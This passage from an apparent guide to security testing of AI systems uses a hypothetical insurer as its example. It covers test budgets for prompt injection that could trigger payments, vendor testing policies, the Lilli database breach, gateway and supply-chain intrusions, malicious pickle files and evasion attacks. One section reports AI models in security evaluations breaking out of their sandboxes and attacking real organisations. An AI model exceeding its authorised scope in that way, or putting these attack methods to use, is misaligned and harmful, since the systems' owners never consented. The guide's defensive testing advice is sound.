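The 30 runs are for screening, since a wording that works one time in ten has only a 4% chance of failing in all 30. The 299 runs are for the acceptance criterion. If none succeeds, the tester can rule out a success rate above 1% for that wording with 95% confidence. The three test cases for the assistant total 2,995 attempts. If the assistant calls the language model five times per attempt, the vendor will bill for about 15,000 calls. The grader needs up to 200,000 queries, but the insurer owns that model and pays only for computing time.

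Prompt injection gets the most time, seven days, although the tester will probably find a vulnerability in the first few. Kroll, a consulting firm, reports on its website that 92% of its AI security assessments found a prompt injection vulnerability and that it rated 80% of those vulnerabilities as high or medium risk. Kroll sells such assessments, and it gives neither a date for these figures nor the number of tests behind them. Even so, a client learns little from a report that only shows injection is possible. The tester should spend most of the seven days finding out what an injected instruction can make the payment tool do, and how often.

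If nobody has tested the system before, a penetration test is usually a better first purchase than red teaming. 7ASecurity's *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026) recommends a penetration test for building a secure baseline, and red teaming for testing whether the client detects and responds to an attack.

### How much access the tester should have

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares what testers can do with different kinds of access. With full access to the model, a tester can run white-box attacks, study the model's internal workings and retrain it. Access to code, training data, documentation and earlier test results is a separate category, which the paper calls "outside-the-box" access.

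More access saves testers time. Many query-based attacks use repeated queries to estimate a quantity that a tester with the parameters can calculate directly. Documentation shows which tests the builder has already run. Access to the components lets a tester examine a guardrail separately from the model behind it, whereas a tester with queries alone sees only that the system refused and may not know which part refused. Casper and colleagues draw these conclusions from published techniques and did not time testers, so any estimate of the days saved in a given project is a matter of judgement.

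Full access is also less of an advantage for testing language models than for testing image models. Attacks on image models are easier to calculate because pixels can change by tiny amounts and words cannot. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most effective attacks on language models use prompts written by people. Full access still lets testers find attacks that people would be unlikely to think of, such as strings of apparent nonsense.

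For the insurer, the options look like this:

| Access | Damage grader | Claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Customer login | Email address, staff chat login |
| Documentation and configuration | Training records, code, earlier test results | System prompt, guardrail settings, tool permissions, logs |
| Full model | Parameters and training photos | Unavailable, because the vendor keeps the parameters |

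The argument for limiting the tester to queries is that a tester with the grader's parameters may find altered photos that no claimant could produce. The insurer might then spend money fixing a weakness that only its own data scientists could exploit. But a fraudster with months to try may still succeed where a tester with a customer login found nothing in five days. A sensible compromise is to search with full access and then repeat each successful attack through the customer app. The report can state which attacks worked in both settings, so that the insurer can fix those weaknesses first.

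The statement of work should list each item the tester receives, because the usual labels are ambiguous. Casper and colleagues use "gray-box access" to mean a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, uses the term to mean access to the logs, prompts, document stores and records of tool calls, but not the model's parameters. The insurer could grant the second kind of access for its assistant today but might be unable to grant the first.

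Vendors decide how much access to give outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to the most advanced models is often limited to queries. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that deeper access may expose trade secrets, which gives model owners a reason for caution. The insurer faces the same risk with its grader on a smaller scale, and can reduce it by having the tester work on the insurer's own machines, so that the parameters stay there.

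### The statement of work

**Target and exclusions.** The document lists the versions of the grader, language model, system prompt and guardrails, since a change to any of them may change the results. It also lists what the tester must leave alone, such as the vendor's servers, the garages' computers and staff's private accounts.

**Environment.** Most of the insurer's tests belong in a copy of the system, with a dummy payment ledger and a mail server that can't deliver outside the test environment. If the copy can send real email, a successful injection may send a real claimant someone else's letter. The copy has to match production in its permissions and filters, or a pass will be weak evidence that the live system is secure. The insurer can then confirm the match with a few checks in production, using invented claims and an account it controls. A threat-led test under DORA, however, has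 to use live systems.

To protect personal data, the tester can replace real claims in the document store with invented ones and give each invented claimant a unique reference number, so that a leak is easy to recognise in the output. If the work requires real letters or photos, the authorisation document should state who may see them, where they are stored and when the tester will delete them.

**Stop conditions.** The tester stops if real money moves, a real person's data appears, traffic reaches a machine not on the list, or there are signs of an actual intruder. The document gives the name and telephone number of someone at the insurer who can halt the test at any hour.

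### Acceptance criteria

A contract might require that "the assistant must be robust against prompt injection". The builder can then point to a hundred attacks that failed and the tester to one that worked, and each can claim that the contract supports them. A measurable version would be:

> The tester knows the system prompt and the guardrail settings, and sends the release version instructions by email and PDF attachment. In 299 runs of each of the five strongest wordings, the assistant makes no payment to an account not already listed in the claim.

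The test criterion specifies the attacker's knowledge, the attack route, the system version, the number of attempts and the event that counts as failure. For the car-damage grader, a criterion could require that, of 200 photos of lightly damaged cars that the model grades correctly, at least 190 keep their grade after the tester crops, blurs or relights them. This is a robust accuracy of at least 95% under those three alterations. It doesn't cover computed changes to the pixels, which need their own figure.

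The number should be based on the harm. At a success rate of 1%, a thief who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one payment. No affordable number of runs will bring the limit close to zero, so the insurer also needs a control that does not depend on the model's judgement. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* argues for checking an agent's actions against explicit permissions before they take effect, and for additional authorisation or human approval of payments. If the payment software blocks payments to any account that the claim doesn't list, the tester can check that rule directly, as with any other program.

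The insurer should choose the limits, because it bears the losses. A firm that built the assistant can advise on what is achievable, but it has an interest in limits its own work will meet.

### Permission from the host and the model supplier

The client can authorise attacks only on what it owns or controls. The insurer's assistant also runs on a cloud host's machines and a vendor's model, and both of those companies have their own rules on testing.

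Cloud hosts tend to be the easier of the two. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* page allows customers of Amazon's cloud service to run penetration tests on their own infrastructure without prior approval, for listed services. Guidance reproduced on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, bars them from testing the AWS services themselves or infrastructure outside their own account. Cobalt, a testing company, says that red-team exercises may need a permission form and that flooding an interface with requests is prohibited, so the query budget needs a rate limit as well as a total. At one query a second, the 200,000 queries to the grader would take about 56 hours.

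Model suppliers are stricter. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits intentionally bypassing its products' guardrails, for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The policy's exception for security testing authorised by the system owner appears in a different section, on breaking into computers and networks, so a consultant who relies on the client's consent alone may breach the policy. OpenAI's policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", and it is unclear whether a test requested by the client counts as unsolicited. OpenRouter passes requests on to many suppliers' models, and its *Red teaming* page requires prior approval because most suppliers' terms do not support such tests.

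Testing without the vendor's approval puts the client at greater risk than the tester. OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide warns that repeated policy violations can lead to an entire organisation losing access. If the tester sends 3,000 hostile emails through the insurer's live account, the vendor's monitoring may flag the insurer as the attacker and shut down claims handling along with the test. Using a separate account isolates the test traffic but may not protect the insurer from losing access. The firm should get the vendor's written approval, covering the accounts, dates and types of attack, before setting a start date.

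### Legal privilege over the results

A test report is a dated list of weaknesses that the client knew about. If the insurer leaves one unfixed and a thief later uses it, claimants who sue will want that report. Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyer about legal advice, may allow the insurer to withhold some of the material.

Companies can easily lose legal privilege, according to panellists at RSAC 2026, a large security conference, whose discussion is reported in TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law*. Kip Boyle, founder of a consulting firm, said that copying lawyers on emails is not enough, and that privilege matters most when a company decides not to fix a finding. David Patariu, an attorney, said that a claim of privilege made after an engineering team has run the test will not stand up in court,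 because it looks like an attempt to hide documents. In-house testers also cannot assert privilege by themselves. Lawyers therefore have to be involved before testing starts, so that the records show from the beginning which work serves legal advice.

Patariu, speaking on the same panel, expects regulators and boards to demand documentation of what a company tested and how it dealt with the findings. A company that treats everything as privileged may have trouble proving that it took reasonable care. The insurer could have a factual test report that it is prepared to show its supervisor, and a separate legal assessment of the findings from its lawyers. The factual report may not be privileged, especially if DORA required the test. The panellists were describing American practice, so an EU insurer needs local advice on how far privilege applies.

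### Containing autonomous testing tools

Some testers now use agents that plan and carry out attacks by themselves. An agent can try far more routes in a day than a person can, but it may also attack systems outside the agreed target. If it comes across an unfamiliar server, it may attack it without first asking the client whose it is, as a human tester could.

Between July and September 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agents aren’t flukes, they’re patterns* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among these developers. In the cases that Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes, the instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. OpenAI's models had escaped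 through a previously unknown software flaw.

An instruction to stay within scope is therefore worth giving, but it cannot be the only limit. For the insurer's test, a firewall should block every destination except the copy of the claims system and the vendor's model interface. Before the tool starts, a person should try to reach the internet from the tool's machine by every available path. Anthropic lists this check and live monitoring among the measures that could have helped prevent its incidents. The tool's passwords should work only in the test environment and expire when the test ends. Invented garages and claimants need names and web addresses that no real person or business uses, so a search for the fake company does not lead to a real one.

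Someone with the authority and means to stop the tool also has to watch it while it runs. The law firm commentary *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, from Lowenstein Sandler, observes that the party that caused the harm held the main records and reviewed them only after an outside event. It suggests that contracts with test vendors require notice of any incident that starts in the vendor's environment and reaches the client's. The insurer should ask for such notice in the statement of work, with a deadline in hours, and specify who reads the tool's logs each day.

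## What does routine security testing of AI components involve?

Routine security testing covers the software around a model, such as its logins, databases, passwords, log files and code libraries. Most of the methods are older than language models. OWASP AI Exchange counts this conventional testing as a separate strategy, alongside performance validation and AI security testing. The 30-day budget for the insurer includes four days of routine testing, enough for one careful pass, so the insurer has to automate the checks it wants to repeat.

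### Logins, permissions and database queries

Besides its chat window, an AI system has many endpoints, which are addresses that apps call to search documents, upload files or save settings. The tester lists the endpoints from the documentation, the code and recorded traffic, then calls each one without logging in. An endpoint fails the test if it returns data or accepts a change, unless the owner made it public on purpose.

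The tester then repeats the calls with a login for each role. A claims handler's login should not give access to administrators' functions. If a claimant's login opens another person's file when the tester changes the claim number in the request, the system has a flaw known as an insecure direct object reference (IDOR).

Reading the settings page is not enough, because the software may not enforce the roles it displays. The security company Check Point found this problem in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to model vendors. Users with minimal privileges could reach administrators' functions, read files on the server and run malware, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*. An outside expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* called such findings "familiar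 application security failures".

In a database injection, an attacker puts database commands where the software expects ordinary data. The standard defence sends the command and the values to the database separately, so the database never runs a value as a command. This protects values but not the names of fields and columns. The tester therefore enters characters with a special meaning in database commands as values, field names and sorting options. The test fails if the input changes what the database does, for example by making it return extra records or delay its reply. An error message that reveals part of the command is a lesser failure, but it helps an attacker refine the next attempt.

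### The Lilli case

In February 2026 the startup CodeWall attacked Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. McKinsey's consultants use Lilli to search the firm's research and discuss client work. McKinsey had not commissioned the attack. CodeWall sells automated security testing, and its account of the attack, *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, ends with an invitation to prospective customers.

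CodeWall says that its agent began on 28 February with only a domain name. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of these endpoints wrote users' search queries to the database. It handled the values safely but copied the field names from each request directly into the database command. Error messages repeated those names, which revealed the flaw. After fifteen more attempts, the replies contained live data. According to CodeWall, the agent could read and write the entire production database within two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the attack used $20 worth of tokens.

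According to CodeWall, the accessible data included 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million document passages used for retrieval. The agent also combined the injection with an IDOR flaw to read individual employees' search histories. CodeWall does not claim to have changed Lilli's system prompts, but it says they were in the same database, so an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command.

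Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) reports that the database held 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall itself counts "95 configs across 12 model types", which include model settings as well as prompts, and lists them among its findings from outside the database. The number of prompts an attacker could have changed is therefore uncertain.

CodeWall alerted McKinsey on 1 March. By CodeWall's timeline, McKinsey closed the open endpoints and blocked the public documentation the next day, and CodeWall published its account on 9 March. McKinsey told The Stack that it had fixed the issue within hours, and that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no sign that the researcher or any other unauthorized person had seen clients' data or confidential information.

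CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts could both be true. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian notes that CodeWall does not distinguish between data its agent could have reached, data it opened and data it copied. CodeWall published no commands or screenshots, so its totals may be row counts instead of records that the agent retrieved. McKinsey's statement covers only client data and does not address whether the agent saw employees' data, although CodeWall says an employee identifier appeared in the replies.

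Kiledjian finds the flaw credible, partly because McKinsey acknowledged and fixed it. He is less convinced that CodeWall has shown that it gained full read and write access within two hours. He also disputes the company's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail", since that depends on what the database records. Michael D'Angelo, co-founder of the AI testing company Promptfoo, writes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the public record does not independently prove every row count. He calls the incident an ordinary software failure that reached an AI system.

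CodeWall's authority to run the test is also in doubt. Price told The Stack that his company regarded compliance with McKinsey's disclosure policy as explicit authorisation, and that McKinsey's team had edited the blog post and agreed to its date. But Kiledjian notes that nobody has confirmed that the policy covered Lilli's production systems. A consulting firm should not rely on a disclosure policy in place of a signed scope.

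Routine testing could have found the 22 endpoints that required no login, because a script can call 200 endpoints without logging in within a few minutes. The injection flaw was harder to find. Price says that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests missed it for more than two years, and that the free scanner OWASP ZAP also missed it. Requiring a login on that endpoint without fixing the injection would have stopped outsiders from exploiting it this way, but any employee still could have. A tester who finds two such flaws together should report them separately so that the client fixes both.

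### Write access to prompts and configuration

The tester lists every account that can change the system prompt, guardrail settings, retrieval sources or tool permissions. In a copy of the system, the tester then tries to change the prompt using the application's own database account. If the change succeeds, the system fails the test, because an attacker could make the same change through any injection flaw in the application.

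In a second test, someone makes an authorised change, and the insurer's staff should be able to see who made it, compare the old and new text, and restore the old version. Wharton recommends version histories, integrity checks, access controls and audit trails for prompts and retrieval data.

The insurer can keep the assistant's system prompt with the program code instead of in the claims database. Any change to the prompt then needs a colleague's approval and goes through the same automatic tests as the code. The retrieval settings need the same protection, since an attacker who can add a folder to the assistant's sources can attack the assistant without changing the prompt.

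### Separation between clients' data

A consulting firm may run one AI platform for several clients. To test whether the platform keeps their data separate, the tester creates two fictional clients, puts a unique phrase in each client's documents, and searches for one client's phrase while logged in as the other. OWASP AI Exchange recommends querying the search index directly, without the language model. If the index returns a forbidden passage, the test fails even if the model does not use it.

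The insurer needs this test for its claimants and for staff who may see only certain claims. The tester should also delete a letter and withdraw access to another, then search for both again. Copies can remain in the index or a temporary store after the original is deleted. Many retrieval systems store text as vectors, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and an attacker who obtains them may be able to reconstruct some of the text. A backup of the index therefore needs as much protection as the letters.

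Data can also leak from places that the application's permissions do not cover. In early 2026 the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases without passwords from Sears Home Services' chatbots and voice assistants. Wharton reports that they held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings. The tester should ask where the insurer keeps transcripts, recordings, test copies and backups, and try to open each without a login.

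### Model output and tool calls

Software that receives a model's output should treat it as untrusted. For example, if the claims assistant's answer contains web code, a chat window without safeguards may run it in the claims handler's browser.

To test whether an application handles a language model's output safely, the tester replaces the model with a program that returns fixed answers. These contain a harmless piece of web code, an image link to the tester's server and a fragment of a database command. The application fails if the browser runs the code or automatically contacts the tester's server, or if the database executes the fragment. Because the answers are fixed, the result doesn't depend on whether the tester can persuade the model to produce such output.

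The payment tool also needs a test that bypasses the model. OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending crafted calls straight to the software that controls access to tools, because injected instructions can override a limit that exists only in the system prompt. The tester could request a payment of €501, a payment to an account that the claim does not list, and a payment on a closed claim. The tool must refuse all three without relying on the model.

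The same test should cover the programs that convert PDFs and photos for the model. The tester sends damaged, oversized and oddly structured files. A program passes if it rejects the file, and fails if the file stops the inbox for everybody or lets the tester read other files on the server.

### Secrets, gateways and spending limits

Programs use secrets, such as passwords, keys and tokens, to access other programs. The tester searches for them in the code and its history, build records, prompts, configuration files and environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. A working key fails the test if it is stored where nobody needs it or permits more than its task requires. The tester also asks the insurer to replace one key as a drill. If this stops claims handling for a day, staff will hesitate to replace a key after a theft.

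Gateways hold many secrets in one place. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe three intrusions that Microsoft investigated:

- **LiteLLM.** The attackers probably used known flaws in a gateway that was open to the internet. They read model vendors' keys and the database password from environment variables, then used the password to copy more keys from the gateway's database. They also installed software that mined cryptocurrency on the server.
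- **RAGFlow.** The attackers altered this retrieval platform so that it sent them every model key an administrator entered afterwards. Replacing the stolen keys would not have helped while that alteration remained, because the attackers would have received the new ones as well.
- **Kestra.** The attackers probably bypassed the login of this workflow tool and created a workflow that ran their own commands. They searched neighbouring programs for secrets and mined cryptocurrency.

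Microsoft's report does not estimate how common such intrusions are, and it promotes Microsoft's detection products. Decoy systems give some independent evidence of attackers' interest. The security company GreyNoise logged more than 91,000 attack sessions against a decoy between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. Some attackers asked trivial questions, such as how many states the US has, to find out which models they could reach.

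The tester tries to open the gateway's administration page from the internet, and then to use its functions from an ordinary account. The tester also asks the gateway to send a model request to a server the tester controls. One of the flaws Check Point found allowed this, and the request included the vendor's key. The tester then tries to connect from the gateway's machine to an address not on the approved list. Gund and Maniath recommend blocking all outgoing connections except those to approved services, which would make it harder for an intruder to send stolen keys out.

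They also recommend giving each team its own key with a spending limit, instead of sharing a master key. To test a limit, the tester sets it to €10 on a trial key and sends requests past that amount. The test fails if the gateway keeps accepting them or if nobody at the insurer receives an alert. A daily limit on claims payments needs a similar test with amounts below €500.

### Logs

The tester carries out an agreed attack, then tells the insurer's staff only that something happened on Tuesday afternoon. The staff should be able to identify the email, the documents the assistant retrieved, the tool calls and the payment from the logs. If they can't, the logs would be of little use after a real attack. The tester also tries to delete or alter log entries from the accounts the assistant and the application use. OWASP AI Exchange includes this check because an attacker who controls an agent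 may try to hide its actions.

Logs that record too much can also expose secrets. In October 2026 attackers stole access tokens belonging to three LiteLLM engineers. The company believes the tokens came from the logs of its own internal gateway, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A coding assistant sometimes included such tokens in its responses, and a gateway that logs responses will store them. Testers should therefore search the logs for keys and claimants' personal data.

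### Software dependencies

The attackers used the stolen tokens to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM on 21 October. They used one engineer's account to start the release, a second to approve it and a third to delete the records. Requiring a second person to approve every release did not stop them, because they controlled both the starting and approving accounts. The malicious code ran every time Python started on an affected machine, even if the application never used LiteLLM.

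It was LiteLLM's second such attack of the year. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* traces the first, in March, to a security scanner called Trivy. LiteLLM's build process didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, so it ran one that attackers had tampered with, which sent them the token for publishing LiteLLM.

To test the insurer's dependencies, the tester compares every installed package with an approved list that gives its version and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The test also covers packages that other packages install and the tools that build and test the software. It fails if a package is missing from the list, if its hash differs, or if the build process automatically installs the newest version.

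Delaying updates reduces the risk of installing a malicious release but leaves known flaws open for longer. The malicious October version was available on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, for an hour and 44 minutes, and the March versions for about 45 minutes. A company that waited three days before each update would have avoided them all. But Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports hundreds of attempts to exploit another flaw in LiteLLM on the day its developers fixed it. The insurer can delay routine updates by a few days and install urgent security fixes as soon as it has checked that the release matches the official source code.

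Staff also need to check which flaws an update fixes. LiteLLM 1.83.9 fixed the two that Check Point found, but eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* describes a login bypass in all versions before 1.84.0.

### Model files that run code

Some model file formats contain instructions as well as numbers. Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, stores the steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call any function that Python can find. Loading a malicious pickle file therefore runs the attacker's commands before the model makes any predictions. The commands have the same access as the program that loaded the file, which on a data scientist's machine may include the training photos and the keys to the cloud account.

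The insurer's damage grader could be exposed to this if its builder started from a public image model, as builders often do. The assistant's language model runs on the vendor's servers, so the insurer never loads its file. But the document store may use a smaller downloaded model to turn text into vectors.

Four measures reduce the risk, and each has gaps:

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
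|---|---|---|
| Scanning the file | Calls to functions known to be dangerous | Dangerous calls that the scanner does not recognise |
| A format that holds only numbers and descriptions, such as safetensors | Commands in the loading steps, because the format has no such steps | Backdoors in the weights; program code that comes with the model |
| Signing | Changes to the file after signing | Harmful content from before signing; signatures made with a stolen key |
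| Component inventory | Listed components with known flaws | Components nobody listed; flaws nobody has reported |

*PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading pickle files safely, shows why scanning is weak on its own. Scanners typically check files against a list of forbidden functions. *PickleBall* describes a file that bypassed one scanner, ModelScan, by calling a forbidden function through a module the scanner allowed. A second scanner, ModelTracer, runs the file and monitors its behavior. It detected the call only after the function had run, so such a scanner should be used only on an isolated machine. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on a newer scanner, describes seven malicious files that bypassed existing scanners by exploiting complicated ways of loading a model.

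Signing would not necessarily have stopped the malicious LiteLLM release either, because it came from the project's own release process. A more useful check compares the build record with the source the user expects. The record for the October container image named the repository as Berri-AI/litellm, but the real one is BerriAI/litellm. An automatic comparison would detect the extra hyphen, which a person could easily overlook.

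An inventory lists the models, datasets, packages and services in a system, with their versions and origins. It lets the insurer find out within minutes whether it uses a component newly reported as compromised, though it doesn't prevent attacks itself. It has to include components inside purchased products, since other platforms often contain LiteLLM without their users' knowledge. The tester can check the inventory by looking up ten components from the running system in the list, then looking for ten listed components in the system. An inventory written once for an audit will usually fail this check within a few months, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls for continuous monitoring.

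To test the loading process, the tester prepares a harmless pickle file that only prints a word to the screen, like the files in the *DITTO* study. If the word appears when the insurer's software loads the file, the software fails the test, whether or not a scanner approved the file first. The usual remedy is to convert outside models to safetensors on an isolated machine and reject every other format in production.

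### The OWASP guides

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes two documents that clients often confuse. Its Top 10 for language-model applications lists the ten risks OWASP considers most serious, such as prompt injection and excessive permissions for agents. Its *AI Testing Guide* describes how to test for such risks. OWASP released version 1.0 of the guide in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, and still classes it as an incubator project.

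The guide contains 32 tests in four layers:

| Layer | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Prompt injection, disclosure of the system prompt, limits on what an agent can do |
| Model | 7 | Evasion, poisoned training sets, membership inference |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Tampering with suppliers' components, exhausting resources, theft of a model during development |
| Data | 5 | Exposure of training data, data leaks during operation, consent |

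Each of the ten risks in the 2025 Top 10 corresponds to at least one of the guide's test titles. "Unbounded consumption", for instance, corresponds to the test for resource exhaustion. The guide also covers predictive models, which the Top 10 does not, so a client who asks only for a "Top 10 test" would get little that applies to the damage grader.

About ten of the 32 tests cover topics outside security in the narrow sense, such as bias, toxic output and the ability to explain a model's decisions. Practical DevSecOps' *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained* attributes this to the guide's broader aim of trustworthy AI, which includes privacy and responsible use. A client on a limited budget can leave these tests to others.

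No test title mentions missing logins or database injection, the two flaws CodeWall reported in Lilli. OWASP covers those in its older guide to testing web applications, so a statement of work for the claims assistant should name both guides.

A third document, OWASP's *AISVS*, lists security requirements for AI systems at three levels and recommends at least the second for most production systems. It suits contracts better than the other two because a buyer can cite individual requirements and ask the supplier for evidence on each.

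### A calendar for the insurer

A test result applies only to the version tested. A new system prompt can weaken the assistant without any change to the program, and the vendor can replace the language model on its own schedule. OWASP AI Exchange advises rerunning tests regularly, and at least before deployment, with the same models, prompts, tools and permissions as in production.

| When | Checks |
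|---|---|
| Every code change (automatic, within minutes) | Call all endpoints without a login and with the wrong role; try injection in values and field names; search for secrets; compare packages with the approved list |
| Before each release | Penetration test of new or changed parts; separation of data; handling of model output; spending limits; log exercise; all acceptance criteria |
| After a change of model | Source, signature, format and inventory entry for a downloaded model; all acceptance criteria for the component |
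| After a change of prompt or guardrail | Approval by a second person; record of the change; acceptance criteria for payments and disclosure |
| After a change of data | For new training photos, their origin and the grader's acceptance criteria; for a new document source, permissions and deletion |
| After a change of tool | Direct calls that the tool must refuse; acceptance criteria for payments and disclosure |
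| Every year | Full penetration test by independent testers; review of all accounts and keys; inventory check; update of the threat model |

The automatic checks should block a change that fails them. If they only send a warning, a developer with a deadline will probably ignore it, and the insurer will have wasted the money it spent on the test.

After a change of model, the tester has to screen the wordings again rather than repeat only the five strongest from the previous test, because the new model may resist those and follow one that failed before. For the payment threat, the test consists of 600 screening attempts, then 1,495 attempts for the acceptance criterion. At five model calls per attempt, the total is about 10,500 calls. At one call a second, the test takes just under three hours and can run overnight.

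The insurer should rent a fixed version of the language model if the vendor offers one, so that it can test the next version before switching. If the vendor offers no fixed version, the insurer can run a small set of attacks every night and assume the model has changed if the results suddenly change.

The yearly test also helps the insurer meet its duty under DORA to test systems that support critical functions. But when somebody reports a compromised package or a serious flaw in a gateway, the insurer should check its inventory the same day rather than wait for the next yearly test. If it has the affected version, it should look for signs of an intruder before it replaces any keys, because of cases like RAGFlow.

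The consulting firm that built or integrated the system usually leaves before most of these checks are due, so the contract should require it to hand over the code, the automatic tests and instructions for running them. The insurer should name one of its staff as responsible for each row of the calendar.

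## How is a predictive model tested against manipulated inputs?

A tester takes inputs that the model classifies correctly, searches for changes that make the model give a wrong answer, and counts how often the search succeeds. The count depends on which changes the tester allows and how hard the tester searches, so it means little without those details.

### The formal problem

Researchers treat an evasion attack as an optimisation problem. Let x be an input, y its correct label and f the model. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker looks for a change δ (delta), within an allowed set S, that makes the loss as large as possible:

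> maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S

The attack succeeds if the model gives the changed input a label other than y.

For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Suppose the insurer's damage grader has three grades (light, moderate and severe) and gives a scratched door a 90% probability of "light", the correct grade. The loss is 0.11. If a change to the photo cuts that probability to 20%, the loss rises to 1.61. The other two grades then share 80%, so at least one of them has 40% or more and the grader gives the wrong answer.

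The label stays at "light" until it flips, so attackers use the loss, which changes with every small adjustment, to tell whether they are getting closer. To get one particular grade, an attacker instead minimizes the loss for that grade.

### The allowed set for photos

Most research on images limits how much each pixel may change. In the tests in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the most common limit lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Other limits cap the total change across the image or the number of pixels that change. Testing against a sticker requires a different limit, which allows any change but only inside a small area.

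None of these limits suits cropping or blurring, since a crop can shift nearly every pixel and still leave an ordinary-looking picture. For such changes, the tester lists the permitted operations and the range of each, such as crops that remove up to 30% of the photo.

The set should also leave out changes that an attacker could not deliver. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a system that takes images directly from a low-resolution camera, which limits an attacker's ability to make small, precise changes. If the insurer's app accepts files from the phone's gallery, a claimant can upload exact pixel values. If it accepts only live pictures, the claimant has to photograph the altered image on paper or a screen, which will probably destroy most fine changes. If the app shrinks and compresses photos, the tester has to include those steps when generating the attack, or some changes that fool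 the model in testing will fail after upload.

### The allowed set for tabular records

Many predictive models in finance take rows of fields as input instead of pictures. Suppose the insurer later buys a model that scores claims for fraud based on the claim form. A claimant can write any description and can change garages with some effort, but cannot alter the policy's start date or the number of earlier claims.

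Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that attacks on tabular data should be modeled with a limit on the attacker's budget rather than on the size of the change. Raising a transaction from $200 to $2,000 is a large change, but a fraudster has no reason to keep it small if the detector lets it through. Under the budget limit, the cost of turning the original record into the altered one must not exceed what the attacker can spend. The cost can differ by field and direction, so raising a value may cost more than lowering it.

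The altered record also has to be possible. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) separates structure constraints, which set the type and range of each field, from relation constraints, which link fields to each other. In its example of a phishing page, every link is empty yet 20% of the links lead to other sites, which is impossible on a real page. On the insurer's form, a repair date before the accident date would also be impossible.

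A tester can enforce these rules during the search or discard impossible records afterwards, and the choice can determine the result. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, attacked a neural network that predicts defaults on loans from the Lending Club platform. A loan's instalment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term, but an ordinary attack produces records that violate this formula. When they discarded impossible records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful ones remained. When they instead recalculated the instalment after every step of the attack, 2,071 remained, and the number rose to 2,832.3 when they also froze the fields that a borrower cannot influence.

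Based on the paper's ratios, the attack caused about 2,830 wrong answers with or without frozen fields, but freezing them made every altered record valid. On a dataset of online card payments, however, freezing fields cut the successes from 93.7 to 4.3, because the attacker could no longer change many of the fields the model relied on. A tester therefore needs a list of changeable fields from somebody who knows the business.

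Published figures often come without a list of the fields an attacker can change. Of the 53 studies reviewed in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), 33 considered which fields an attacker can change, and 13 covered changeable fields, structure and relations together.

For files, the allowed set is the bytes that an attacker can change without stopping the file from opening or working, such as the text of a comment. The Gmail study below uses this set.

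### How attackers search for δ

**Gradient attacks** are the white-box method. The attacker uses the model's parameters to compute the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss. In projected gradient descent, the standard method, the attacker repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and resets any pixel that exceeds the limit on total change to that limit. With a limit of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at 120 might go to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stay there while other pixels continue to change.

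**Query-only attacks** differ in whether they need the model's scores. Square Attack changes a random square of the image and keeps the change if the score for the correct label falls. HopSkipJump works without scores. It starts from an input the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original input for as long as the answer stays wrong. These methods also work on models built from decision trees, which are common in fraud detection and have no usable gradient. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports success rates often above 95% for query-only attacks on tabular models, including models that decide credit card applications.

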